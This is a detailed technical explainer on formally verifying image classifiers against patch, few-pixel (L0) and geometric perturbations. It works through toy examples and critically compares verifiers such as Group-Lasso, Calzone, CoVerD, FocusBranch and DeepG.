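The ReLUs need a relaxation too. A ReLU with input a and output b satisfies b ≥ 0, b ≥ a and b(b − a) = 0. The last condition contains products of unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, collects these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of true products never has negative eigenvalues, so the relaxation is sound. Li and colleagues describe semidefinite verifiers as quite tight but slow, taking several hours to a day for networks of about a thousand neurons.

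Nakagawa and colleagues measured how loose Group-Lasso is on 50 MNIST images shrunk to 5×5 pixels, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1. Group-Lasso raised the optimal value by 0.34% on average compared with modeling the choice of group exactly. A simpler relaxation, which only limits the L2 norm of the change to the whole image, raised it by 20.76%. Letting every group change by ε at once raised it by 92.82%. The exact model of the group choice also relaxes the ReLUs, so the 0.34% leaves out any error from that relaxation.

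Group-Lasso took less than 3% as long as the version with yes/no variables, and on the largest of the four test networks it took 0.081 seconds against 115.84. But Nakagawa and colleagues did not time the obvious alternative, enumeration. Their rule for dividing images splits a 5×5 image into five groups, four 2×2 squares and the nine leftover pixels, so enumeration would mean solving five problems without yes/no variables. If each took about as long as the Group-Lasso problem, all five would take less than half a second. They write that the computation needed for enumeration grows exponentially with the number of positions, but for a single patch it grows linearly.

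### What the 91% measures

The main results come from full-sized MNIST images and two fully connected networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and one with three of 100 each. Each network has an ordinary version and one trained adversarially, on images that an attack had altered. The table gives the share of 100 test images that each method verified, with k = 1. CROWN-IBP combines CROWN with interval bounds.

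| Network | ε | Group-Lasso | Bounded MILP | CROWN | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Smaller, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% | 2% |
| Larger, ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| Larger, adversarially trained | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The headline result, 91% compared with at most 70% for earlier methods, is for the smaller adversarially trained network. On the larger ordinary network, MILP and CROWN reach 84%, compared with 69% for the new method.

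The specification behind these numbers is much narrower than the usual one for patches. Each group has four pixels on a fixed grid, so a patch that straddles two groups is excluded. The L2 bound is also far too small to model a sticker. With ε = 0.1, all four pixels in a group may change by 0.05 each, or one pixel may change by 0.1. Painting four black pixels white would require ε = 2. On the toy image, changing a 2×2 group with ε = 0.1 can lower the margin by only 0.1 × √2.5 ≈ 0.16, which leaves a margin of 2.64, while an unrestricted 2×2 patch can reduce it to 0.2. "Verified" also means only that the attack cannot produce one particular wrong label, whereas a full specification covers all nine wrong labels.

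It is also unclear whether the earlier methods had to prove robustness to the same perturbations. Nakagawa and colleagues write only that each method ran "under the corresponding perturbation set", and describe the baselines as methods for L_p norms, which include L2 and L-infinity. Several details suggest that the baselines had to cover changes to the whole image. The plotted MILP perturbation spreads into the background, which an attack on one group could not do. MILP is a complete method, so given enough time it would verify every image that Group-Lasso verifies if both used the same set. The experiment also follows the evaluation method of Li and colleagues, who tested verifiers on L-infinity balls.

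If the baselines did run on such balls, they had to prove a much stronger property, robustness when all 784 pixels change by up to ε at once. Nakagawa and colleagues attribute Group-Lasso's lead to its tighter bounds on images with small margins, but the difference in sets could explain it too. A fairer comparison would run CROWN on each of the 196 groups as a separate box. The baselines' win on the larger ordinary network holds either way, because a proof for the whole-image ball also covers the small patches inside it. Group-Lasso therefore failed to verify at least 15 images that were robust.

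Several methods could verify robustness to patches before Nakagawa and colleagues introduced what they call the first formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks. They classify the work of Chiang and colleagues as a defence, but its certification step is a sound patch verifier for any network that interval bounds can handle. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* sped up patch verification in 2021, and Ugare and colleagues included patches in their 2022 evaluation. Guo and colleagues published their verifier in 2023 and also claimed to be first, although they cite two earlier methods for single-colour patches at whole-pixel positions. Nakagawa and colleagues have a better case for their narrower claim to be the first to treat the choice of patch position as a group-sparsity constraint inside a verifier.

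## Specifying and verifying robustness to a few changed pixels (L0)

An L0 perturbation changes a few pixels, which may lie anywhere in the image and take any value. The size parameter is a whole number t, the largest number of pixels that may change. The perturbation set is known as the L0 ball of radius t:

B_t(x) = { x′ : x′_i ≠ x_i for at most t pixels i },

with every value of x′ between 0 and 1 as usual. The name comes from the L0 "norm" of a vector, which counts its non-zero entries. Here the vector is the difference x′ − x. A larger ball contains the smaller ones, so a proof for five pixels also covers four.

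When the margin is linear, the worst attack changes the pixels with the largest effects first. In the nine-pixel stroke example, painting a stroke pixel black lowers the margin by that pixel's value, which is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.9. Painting a side pixel white lowers it by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The original margin of 2.8 therefore falls to 1.9 with one changed pixel, 1.0 with two, 0.2 with three and −0.25 with four, so the classifier is robust at this image for t up to 3.

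### Counting pixels or colour values

For colour images, a specification has to state whether t counts pixels or single colour values. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) count pixels in *FOCUSBRANCH*, so with t = 3 on a CIFAR-10 image, nine of the network's 3,072 inputs can change. If t counts colour values instead, only three inputs can change, such as the red values of three pixels or all three values of one pixel.

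A proof of robustness to t changed pixels also covers t changed channel values, because t values lie in at most t pixels. For colour images, a proof that counts values needs a radius of 3t to cover t pixels, so a result that gives only "t = 3" is ambiguous. The two conventions coincide for greyscale images. The mismatch can also affect attacks. Deng and colleagues did not run their usual attack on CIFAR-10 because that attack counts values rather than pixels.

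### One box is too large and the small ones are too many

Like the patch specification, the L0 ball is a union of boxes, here one for each choice of t pixels. But a 5×5 patch has only 576 positions on an MNIST image, whereas the number of ways to choose t of 784 pixels grows very quickly:

| t | Choices of t pixels in a 28×28 image |
|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
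| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Proving one box for each choice of t pixels works for t = 1 and t = 2 but soon becomes impractical as t grows. In an example from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a fast verifier took about 16 milliseconds per box. At that speed, t = 5 would take more than a thousand years on one GPU.

The opposite approach is to put a single box around the whole ball. Even at t = 1, every pixel is 0 in some image of the ball and 1 in another, so the smallest such box contains all possible images. To pass this test, a classifier would have to give every image the same label, so no useful classifier can pass. On the toy image, the worst margin in the box is −2.5, the same as for the box around all the patches, although changing a single pixel leaves a margin of at least 1.9.

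A practical verifier needs something in between, with sets large enough to cover many choices of pixels at once and small enough to prove.

### Covering many choices with one box

Calzone, a verifier published in 2023, relies on the fact that a network robust to arbitrary changes in 30 particular pixels is also robust to changes in any five of them, as Shapira and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper. Verifiers that work on boxes can often handle far more than five free pixels, so Calzone looks for a covering design, which is a collection of larger pixel sets, called blocks, such that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one block. If the network is robust on the box of every block, it is robust on the whole L0 ball of radius t.

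The toy image has a covering design that we can check by hand. For t = 2 there are 36 pairs of pixels. Take as blocks the three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals of the 3×3 grid, where a diagonal that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. This gives 12 blocks of three pixels. Each block contains three pairs, and 12 × 3 = 36, so every pair lies in exactly one block. The worst margins are as follows:

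| Blocks | Number | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| Middle column | 1 | 0.2 |
| Side columns | 2 | 1.45 |
| Top and bottom rows, and the diagonals through the top or bottom of the stroke | 6 | 1.0 |
| Centre row, and the diagonals through the centre | 3 | 1.1 |

All the margins are positive, so 12 boxes are enough for a proof that would otherwise take 36. Using fewer boxes loses some precision. The lowest margin here is 0.2 because the box for the middle column lets all three stroke pixels change, whereas changing only two pixels can't push the margin below 1.0.

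Larger blocks mean fewer boxes to check, but more of the proofs fail. Suppose the design had a block of four pixels, made up of the whole stroke and the top left corner. Its worst margin is −0.25, so the proof fails, even though no pair inside the block can change the label. Splitting the block into three smaller ones still covers its six pairs: the stroke, the corner with the top and centre of the stroke, and the corner with the top and bottom of the stroke. Their margins are 0.2, 0.65 and 0.55, all positive, so the proof succeeds for each block.

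Calzone automates this procedure. It first runs GPUPoly, a box verifier that computes DeepPoly's relaxation on a graphics processor, on 400 random pixel sets of every size up to 99 to estimate how often a block of a given size can be proved and how long that takes. It uses these estimates to choose a decreasing series of block sizes, ending at t, that should minimise the total time. It then takes a covering design with blocks of the first size from a stored collection and tries to prove the blocks one by one. When GPUPoly fails on a block, Calzone splits it into blocks of the next size. If GPUPoly fails on a block of only t pixels, a MILP solver decides it exactly, and any counterexample ends the run. Because the solver decides every block left at this last stage, the method is complete as well as sound, given enough time.

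The number of blocks in the first covering largely determines the running time. The smallest possible covering is unknown for most sizes, but the Schönheim bound gives a lower limit on the number of blocks for a given block size. For 784 pixels, Calzone's stored coverings were on average 4 times as large as this bound for t = 4 and 8.4 times as large for t = 5. At t = 5, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours.

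### Smaller coverings from finite geometry

The rows, columns and diagonals above come from finite geometry, in which "lines" are sets of points that meet in regular ways. Another well-known example, the Fano plane, has seven points and seven lines of three points each:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Every two points lie on exactly one line, so the seven lines cover all 21 pairs. Geometries of this kind give very small coverings for larger t too, but only for certain sizes. In the projective family, to which the Fano plane belongs, the number of points v′ and the block size k′ must satisfy

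v′ = (q^(m+1) − 1)/(q − 1) and k′ = (q^t − 1)/(q − 1),

where q is a power of a prime number and m is a whole number that is at least t. The Fano plane has q = 2, m = 2 and t = 2. No suitable choice gives 784 points, so Calzone could not use such a covering for MNIST.

Shapira and colleagues solved this problem in CoVerD, the successor to Calzone. CoVerD starts from a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, picks random points to represent the pixels, and deletes the other points from every block. Any t of the remaining points still lie together in some block, because they did before the deletion. The paper calls the resulting covering, whose blocks have different sizes, a covering verification design.

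For example, if an image has four pixels and we keep points 1 to 4 of the Fano plane, the blocks shrink to {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} and three single points. The single points contain no pairs, so we can skip them and cover all six pairs with four blocks. If we keep points 4 to 7 instead, we get an empty block and the six pairs themselves, which saves nothing. In both cases, the sizes of the seven blocks have mean 12/7 and variance 24/49. For an image with v pixels, the mean is always v·k′/v′, and Shapira and colleagues prove that the variance also does not depend on which points we keep.

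CoVerD uses these formulas to compare many candidate designs without constructing them, which would take too much time and memory. It treats the block sizes as normally distributed with the known mean and variance, then predicts the running time from sampled success rates, much as Calzone does. The designs have on average 8% fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound for t = 4, and 15% for t = 5. They can fall below the bound because it applies to designs with blocks of equal size, while a covering verification design may contain some blocks much larger than its mean block size.

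One run in the paper shows the trade-off between the size and number of blocks. It used an MNIST digit, a fully connected network with six layers of 200 neurons, and t = 4. One candidate design had 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels, and another had 292,561 blocks averaging 34. GPUPoly proved 66% of sampled blocks with 41 pixels and 94% of those with 34, so CoVerD chose the second design, although it had about twice as many blocks. CoVerD predicted that verification would take 21.2 minutes, and it took 23.5 on eight GPUs. GPUPoly ran 659,326 times, about 24,000 times fewer than there are choices of four pixels, and the MILP solver never ran.

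For robust images, CoVerD was faster than Calzone by an average factor of 1.3 at t = 3, 2.8 at t = 4 and 5.1 at t = 5. It also proved some images robust at t = 6, a radius not tested in the Calzone experiments, in as little as 42 minutes. Calzone was sometimes faster on easy images, which both finish quickly.

Colour images remained much harder to verify. At t = 3, proving a robust image took about 5.8 million GPUPoly calls on average for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 25,000 for a similar network trained on Fashion-MNIST's greyscale clothing images. The larger CIFAR-10 images, with 1,024 pixels instead of 784, only double the number of triples, so most of the increase must come from smaller provable blocks. This is plausible because each free pixel in a colour image frees three inputs.

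### The top-t bound and the convex hull

For each block, Calzone and the original CoVerD prove a stronger property than L0 robustness requires. With a block of 34 pixels, they prove robustness to changing all 34 at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes some of this excess with the top-t bound.

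As with the stroke, we find a lower bound on a linear function of the pixels by computing the most that each pixel can lower it and subtracting the t largest of these effects from the original value. For a colour pixel, we first add the effects of its three values. On the middle column of the toy image with t = 2, this rule gives 2.8 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.0, whereas the box gives 0.2.

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input pixels, so a verifier can apply the top-t rule at every neuron. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work through an example with three inputs, two ReLUs and t = 2, where the goal is to prove that the output cannot be negative. Using the enclosing box as the input set gives a lower bound of −1 on the output, which is too loose to prove this. The top-t rule raises the bound to 0.05, which is sufficient.

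Linear bounds can handle the L0 ball exactly, even though the ball is not convex. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) For example, if two images each have one changed pixel, in different places, the image halfway between them has two changed pixels, so it is outside the ball for t = 1. But a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Replacing the ball with its convex hull therefore loses no precision at this step.

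Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also describe the hull exactly. For each pixel, let d_i be the distance it has moved from its original value, as a share of the distance to the limit (0 or 1) in that direction. The convex hull consists of all images with values between 0 and 1 for which

Σ_i d_i ≤ t.

If every pixel of the toy stroke gets darker by a third, each has d_i = 1/3 and the sum is 1, so the image lies in the hull for t = 1 even though three pixels have changed. Its margin is 2.8 − 2.6/3 ≈ 1.93, which is no worse than the 1.9 that a single changed pixel can cause.

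Both conditions are needed. Without the limits of 0 and 1, one pixel could move t times as far as it should, so the lower bound becomes the original value minus t times the largest single effect. On the toy image, this gives 0.1 instead of 0.2 at t = 3, and −0.8 instead of −0.25 at t = 4. In tests on random blocks, the set without these limits proved fewer blocks than even the plain box did for t above 4. Yet it has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels, so a small volume is a poor guide to whether a set suits a verifier.

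The top-t bound by itself rarely proves an L0 specification for a whole image. Even at t = 1, where checking 784 separate boxes would be enough, it proved only 36 to 57 of about 94 robust images on three convolutional MNIST networks, and none on a larger MNIST network or any of the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exception was one fully connected MNIST network, where it proved 94 of 97. The bound loses precision inside the network because it is computed for each neuron using the pixel that affects that neuron most, and this pixel can differ from one neuron to the next. The ReLU relaxation then has to allow for all these changes together, although no single attack could cause them all.

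A block has fewer pixels to choose from, so the loss is smaller and the top-t bound can prove larger blocks than the box can. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added this bound to CoVerD and measured speed-ups of 1.24 to 7.07 times, with a geometric mean of 3.16. They used the largest t tried in earlier work for each network, with eight GPUs and a five-hour limit per image, and excluded images on which the original CoVerD always timed out. The new version was slower on some images, but only where both versions finished within minutes.

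The rule is older. Chiang and colleagues proposed it in 2020, as did the developers of auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, though only for pixels with a single value between 0 and 1. The 2024 CoVerD paper's suggestion that Calzone was the first deterministic L0 verifier is therefore hard to accept, unless "verifier" means a complete one.

A verifier can give wrong results if it assumes the wrong range of pixel values. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA reported "verified" for some images with known counterexamples. They traced the error to its L0 code, which assumes inputs between 0 and 1 whatever bounds the user supplies. Many networks take standardised inputs, which are shifted and rescaled and can lie well outside that range. The implementation was therefore unsound for such networks, although the mathematical method is sound.

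### FocusBranch

Even with the top-t bound, CoVerD still requires all t changed pixels to lie inside one block. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. Each node in its search has a pixel set S and a level l between 0 and t, and represents all images in the L0 ball with at most t − l changed pixels outside S. The node is a CoVerD block when l = t, because no pixel outside S may change, and the whole ball when l = 0, because all t changed pixels may lie outside S.

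A variant of the top-t rule bounds a linear function on a node by summing the l largest effects inside S and the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels. On the toy image with t = 3, if S is the left column and l = 1, the largest effect in S is 0.45 and the two largest elsewhere are 0.9 each. The worst margin is therefore 2.8 − 0.45 − 1.8 = 0.55. This is higher than the 0.2 for the whole ball because the attacker can no longer paint all three stroke pixels.

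If FocusBranch cannot prove a node, it applies one of two branching rules. The first applies when S has more than l pixels and uses a covering design on S. In Deng and colleagues' example, S = {1,3,7,8} and l = 2. Every pair from S is in at least one of the sets {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, so three new nodes with these sets, still at level 2, replace the old one.

The second rule is for nodes in which S has exactly l pixels. It creates a new node for each pixel not yet in S, adding that pixel to S and raising the level by 1. This fixes the location of the attack one pixel at a time. Suppose t = 5 on an MNIST image and the bound for the whole ball fails. The search then tries 784 nodes at level 1, each with a single pixel in S and up to four changes anywhere else. If it proves the node for a pixel, no attack that includes that pixel can succeed, so the search can drop the pixel. If 50 pixels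 remain, the search has to try only 1,225 of the 306,936 pairs at level 2. Proving one pair rules out attacks on about 79 million sets of five pixels.

When the level reaches t and S has only t pixels, a MILP solver decides the node, as in Calzone. FocusBranch is therefore sound and complete if the solver is.

The search can begin at any level. For example, if it begins at level 3 with S as the whole image, the first covering must contain every choice of three pixels instead of every choice of five, but each node must allow two further changes anywhere. The best starting level depends on the network and the image. A planner samples nodes at every level, estimates how often they can be proved and how long each takes, and picks the starting level and block sizes with the lowest predicted time.

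On convolutional networks, the planner nearly always starts at level t, where FocusBranch works like CoVerD with the top-t bound. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the structure of these networks, in which a neuron in an early layer depends on a small window of pixels. If even one or two changed pixels can be anywhere, each neuron's bound has to cover the case where they fall inside its window, so the bounds become loose throughout the layer. At level t, most neurons have few or no changed pixels in their windows.

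Both rules help when the planner has a real choice. On one fully connected network at t = 5, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 images. It verified 56 when Deng and colleagues started every search at level t, and 49 when they started every search at level 0.

### How much better FocusBranch is

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, most of them on 100 images. The table adds up their results for the 11 networks tested at every t from 3 to 6, all of which are MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks.

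| t | Images left to verify | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD verified 100 of the 740 at t = 5. A plain MILP encoding of the L0 ball proved 1,245 specifications on the fully connected networks over all four radii, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch, but none on the convolutional networks.

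The second column leaves out misclassified images and images for which an attack or a verifier had already found a counterexample. At t = 5, the 11 networks classified 1,058 of 1,100 images correctly, and 318 of those had known counterexamples. The verifier proved robustness for 641 of the remaining 740, a success rate of 87%. The networks' average certified accuracy is lower because it counts all 1,100 images. It is 58% at t = 5 and 33% at t = 6.

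The time limit was 30 minutes per image on four GPUs, whereas the CoVerD papers allowed five hours on eight older ones, so CoVerD's low count doesn't mean that it can't verify the other images. Five of the six fully connected networks did not appear in the earlier papers. Deng and colleagues trained these five for L0 robustness, which they say generally makes networks easier to verify. On the sixth, taken from the earlier work, FocusBranch verified 47 of 68 images at t = 5, and CoVerD with top-t verified 9.

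Some of the lead comes from better use of the hardware. FocusBranch sends many nodes to a GPU in one batch, which CoVerD with top-t cannot do. To separate this effect from the algorithm, Deng and colleagues ran both tools again on a single GPU without any parallel work, mostly at t = 5 and t = 6:

| Networks | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t | Speed-up where both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5 times |
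| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1 times |
| All | 432 | 352 | 2.9 times |

The advantage remains on fully connected networks, so the new branching is a real improvement there, but it disappears on convolutional networks, as one would expect if the planner almost always chooses CoVerD's starting level. The comparison is a little unfair to FocusBranch because its planner had fewer samples in this test. Small differences are also unreliable because results vary between runs. On one network at t = 5, FocusBranch verified 15 images and CoVerD with top-t verified 18, but when Deng and colleagues repeated the run with the same settings, FocusBranch verified 18 and CoVerD verified 12.

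There is little evidence beyond small greyscale images. The largest network, with about 35,000 neurons, was tested only at t = 3 on ten MNIST images, of which FocusBranch verified eight and CoVerD with top-t verified seven. Only one CIFAR-10 network was tested, also at t = 3 on ten images, of which five remained after the exclusions. FocusBranch verified four of these and CoVerD with top-t verified three, but the CoVerD result comes from the earlier paper's experiments on different hardware, with the 30-minute limit applied afterwards. Deng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nine free inputs, which loosen the bounds and leave much of the verification to the MILP solver.

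## Specifying and verifying rotation, translation, scaling and shearing

Geometric perturbations change almost every pixel, but one or two numbers determine all the changes. Rotation has an angle, scaling and shearing each have a factor, and translation has a horizontal and a vertical distance. L0 perturbations, by contrast, are hard to verify because there are so many ways to choose the changed pixels.

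If g(θ) is the image that results from transforming the original with parameter θ, the perturbation set is

{ g(θ) : θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max }.

An MNIST image is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Rotating the image by an increasing angle traces a curve through this space. Translating it traces a surface because translation has two parameters, and each further transformation adds a dimension.

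### Computing the transformed image

To transform an image, a program finds the point in the original that each pixel of the new image comes from. This gives every new pixel exactly one value. The table lists these inverse coordinate maps as *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) defines them. The coordinates u and v run right and up from the centre of the image.

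| Transformation | Parameters | Source of the new pixel at (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (u cos φ + v sin φ, v cos φ − u sin φ) |
| Translation | distances a and b | (u − a, v − b) |
| Scaling | factor 1 + λ | (u/(1 + λ), v/(1 + λ)) |
| Shearing | factor γ | (u − γv, v) |

The source point usually lies between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the pixels around it. For a source point (u′, v′), the new value is

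Σ_p x_p · max(0, 1 − |u′ − u_p|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − v_p|),

where the sum runs over all pixels p of the original, with values x_p and positions (u_p, v_p). At most four of the weights are above zero.

Suppose we rotate the nine-pixel stroke by 30° anticlockwise. The top middle pixel is at (0, 1), so its source is (0.5, 0.866), halfway between the middle and right columns and a little below the top row. The pixel's value falls from 0.9 to about 0.49.

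A shift is easier to follow by hand. If we shift the stroke right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1, each new pixel is 1 − s times its old value plus s times the value of its left neighbour. The left column has no left neighbour, so we use 0 (black) there. The middle column then sums to 2.6 − 2.3s, the right column to 0.3 + 2.3s and the left column to 0.3 − 0.3s, which gives a margin of

2.8 − 3.3s.

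The classifier is therefore robust to right shifts of up to 0.82 pixels, with a worst margin of 0.094.

### Fill values and interpolation are part of the specification

The value used outside the original image can decide whether a specification is true. If we repeat the border pixels instead of filling with black, the left column of the shifted stroke stays at 0.1 and the margin becomes 2.8 − 3.45s. At s = 0.82 the margin is −0.029, so the specification that held with black fill is now false.

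Yang and colleagues fill the areas left empty by a transformation with black by default, as earlier work did, but their method also supports other fills by padding the image first and cropping it afterwards. Black fill suits MNIST, where the background is already black. In a rotated photograph, it leaves black wedges in the corners that would not appear if the camera had been tilted instead.

The verification result also depends on the interpolation method. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel instead of averaging, so any shift of more than half a pixel moves the stroke by a whole pixel. The margin is then −0.5, and the specification fails for shifts that are harmless under bilinear interpolation.

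Some specifications avoid interpolation by allowing only whole-pixel shifts. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) define translation this way in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* and try every shift in turn. Under this definition, "translation by up to two pixels" in each direction covers 25 images, whereas in most of the work below it also includes every fractional shift in that range.

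When a specification combines transformations, it also has to give their order, because the result of rotating and shearing an image depends on which comes first. Papers also use different formulas for added brightness and contrast. Yang and colleagues limit the result to between 0 and 1, but the formula in the earlier paper they compare against has no such limit.

### Why a curve is hard to enclose

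Mohapatra and colleagues explain why testing many angles along the curve cannot verify a classifier over the whole range when the parameter is a real number. Even with a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°, correct labels at 30° and 30.00009° do not rule out an error between them. Pei and colleagues could enumerate brightness shifts only because rounding to whole-number pixel values left finitely many images.

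A verifier can instead enclose the curve in a set it can handle. An L-infinity ball is a poor choice because a small shift can turn a white pixel at the edge of a stroke nearly black. Shifting the toy stroke by 0.82 pixels changes some pixels by 0.656, and the worst margin over the ball of that radius is about −1.14.

The smallest box around the curve is much better but still too large. It gives each pixel the interval of values that pixel takes as s goes from 0 to 0.82. The worst image in the box has the middle and right columns from s = 0.82 and the left column from s = 0. No single shift produces this image, but its margin is −0.029, so the proof fails even though the specification is true.

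Tighter enclosures are also limited, because most verifiers need a convex input set. A convex set that contains the curve also contains its convex hull, including every average of two rotated images. Averaging the upright stroke with a copy rotated by 90° gives a plus sign, which a classifier that can tell strokes from plus signs should label differently. A proof that uses one convex set for the whole range from 0° to 90° then cannot succeed, even if the classifier labels every rotated stroke correctly. Real digits have the same problem, since two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 can average to an image that looks like an 8.

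### Splitting the parameter range

To tighten the approximation, verifiers usually split the parameter range into small intervals and check each one separately. Within a small interval, each pixel varies less, and averages of the rotated images stay close to real rotations. If verification succeeds on every interval, the property holds over the whole range.

In the toy case, two pieces are enough. For s from 0 to 0.41, the box has a worst margin of 1.3855. For s from 0.41 to 0.82, the left column is no brighter than at s = 0.41, and the worst margin rises from −0.029 to 0.0325. Both pieces have positive worst margins, so the specification holds.

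The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of parameters. Yang and colleagues covered MNIST rotations between −30° and 30° with 240 intervals of 0.25°. They covered translations of up to two pixels in every direction with 6,400 squares, each 0.05 pixels wide. A verifier can therefore use either a tight enclosure, which allows wide intervals, or a fast one, which makes it practical to check many narrow intervals.

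### DeepG

The straightforward way to bound a rotated pixel is to pass an interval of angles through the sine and cosine, then through the products and sums of the interpolation. Each operation loses some precision. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treat the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function. For each pixel, their system DeepG finds a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the transformation's parameters. It finds each bound in three steps, shown here for the lower bound.

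It starts by sampling. In Balunović and colleagues' example, an MNIST digit rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°), and one pixel has these values at five random angles:

| φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

DeepG looks for the line that is closest to these points on average without rising above any of them. Linear programming gives 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7.

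This line is not yet a sound bound, because the pixel may drop below it at an angle that DeepG did not sample. To limit how far, DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the gap between the pixel value and the line cannot change faster than L per radian. It obtains L by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the transformation. If the gap is r at the midpoint of an interval of width w, then the gap is at least

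r − L·w/2

everywhere in that interval.

The last step is to correct the line. Over a wide interval the estimate is too pessimistic, so DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the worst estimate until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance ε. These splits take little compute because they involve only the pixel function, not the network. DeepG then lowers the line by the largest possible violation. In the example, it finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it subtracts 0.10 and gets the sound bound 0.97 − 0.90φ.

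The bounds of all pixels refer to the same φ, so the network verifier, here DeepPoly, can account for the pixels changing together. On the toy stroke, every pixel value is linear in s for shifts of up to one pixel, so linear bounds are exact. They prove the whole range up to 0.82 without splitting it and give the true worst margin of 0.094.

### What DeepG could prove

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval bounds on 100 images per dataset, using the same splits for both. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction, DeepG verified 87.8% of the correctly classified images and interval bounds verified 7.1%. For translations of up to two pixels, DeepG verified 77.0% and interval bounds verified none.

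They also built a stronger baseline that keeps linear bounds through each operation of the transformation. It does better than intervals but falls well short of enclosing the whole transformation at once:

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear bounds for each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling, up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing, up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

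These percentages cover only correctly classified images, so they are not certified accuracies. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, DeepG's 87.8% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 65% in later papers.

The tolerance in the correction step affects the results more than the number of samples does. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG verified 54.8% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Lowering only the tolerance, to 0.01, raised this to 96.5% and increased the time from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised it only to 98.2% and took 46 seconds.

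The way the network was trained also makes a large difference. Balunović and colleagues trained one MNIST network in several ways and tried to verify translations of up to two pixels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images broken by random translations | Verified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| With randomly translated images | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial, against small pixel changes | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
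| Both | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on translated images makes the network robust to translation, but DeepG still proves fewer than half of the cases. The enclosure around the translated images also contains images that differ from them by something like pixel noise. The proof can succeed only if the network tolerates this noise too, which is why adding adversarial training helps.

On a much larger CIFAR-10 network of 312,000 neurons, DeepG verified 91.1% of the correctly classified images for rotations of up to 2°, compared with 1.3% using intervals. Computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds on average, and the network verifier then took 528 seconds per image.

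### Extra layers in front of the network

To verify rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues' tool Semantify-NN puts extra layers in front of the network that take the angle as input. Others have used such layers for brightness and partly covered pixels. Semantify-NN handles translation by enumeration instead, and does not cover scaling or shearing.

Mohapatra and colleagues tighten the bounds on the new layers with what they call implicit splitting. It divides the angle range but still runs the verifier on the network only once, so it adds little computation. However, that single run has to cover the averages of all the rotated images in the range, so a wide range still needs ordinary splitting as well. Yang and colleagues describe Semantify-NN as strictly less precise than DeepG.

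### FGV and training for geometric robustness

Yang and colleagues chose speed over precision in their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which encloses each piece of the parameter range in a box and passes the box through the network with interval bounds. FGV first computes the source points of all pixels as intervals, then the interpolation weights. Neither depends on the pixel values, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image of the same size. It stores only the nonzero weights, typically less than 1% of the total. For each image, it then multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products, which a GPU can do for thousands of images at once.

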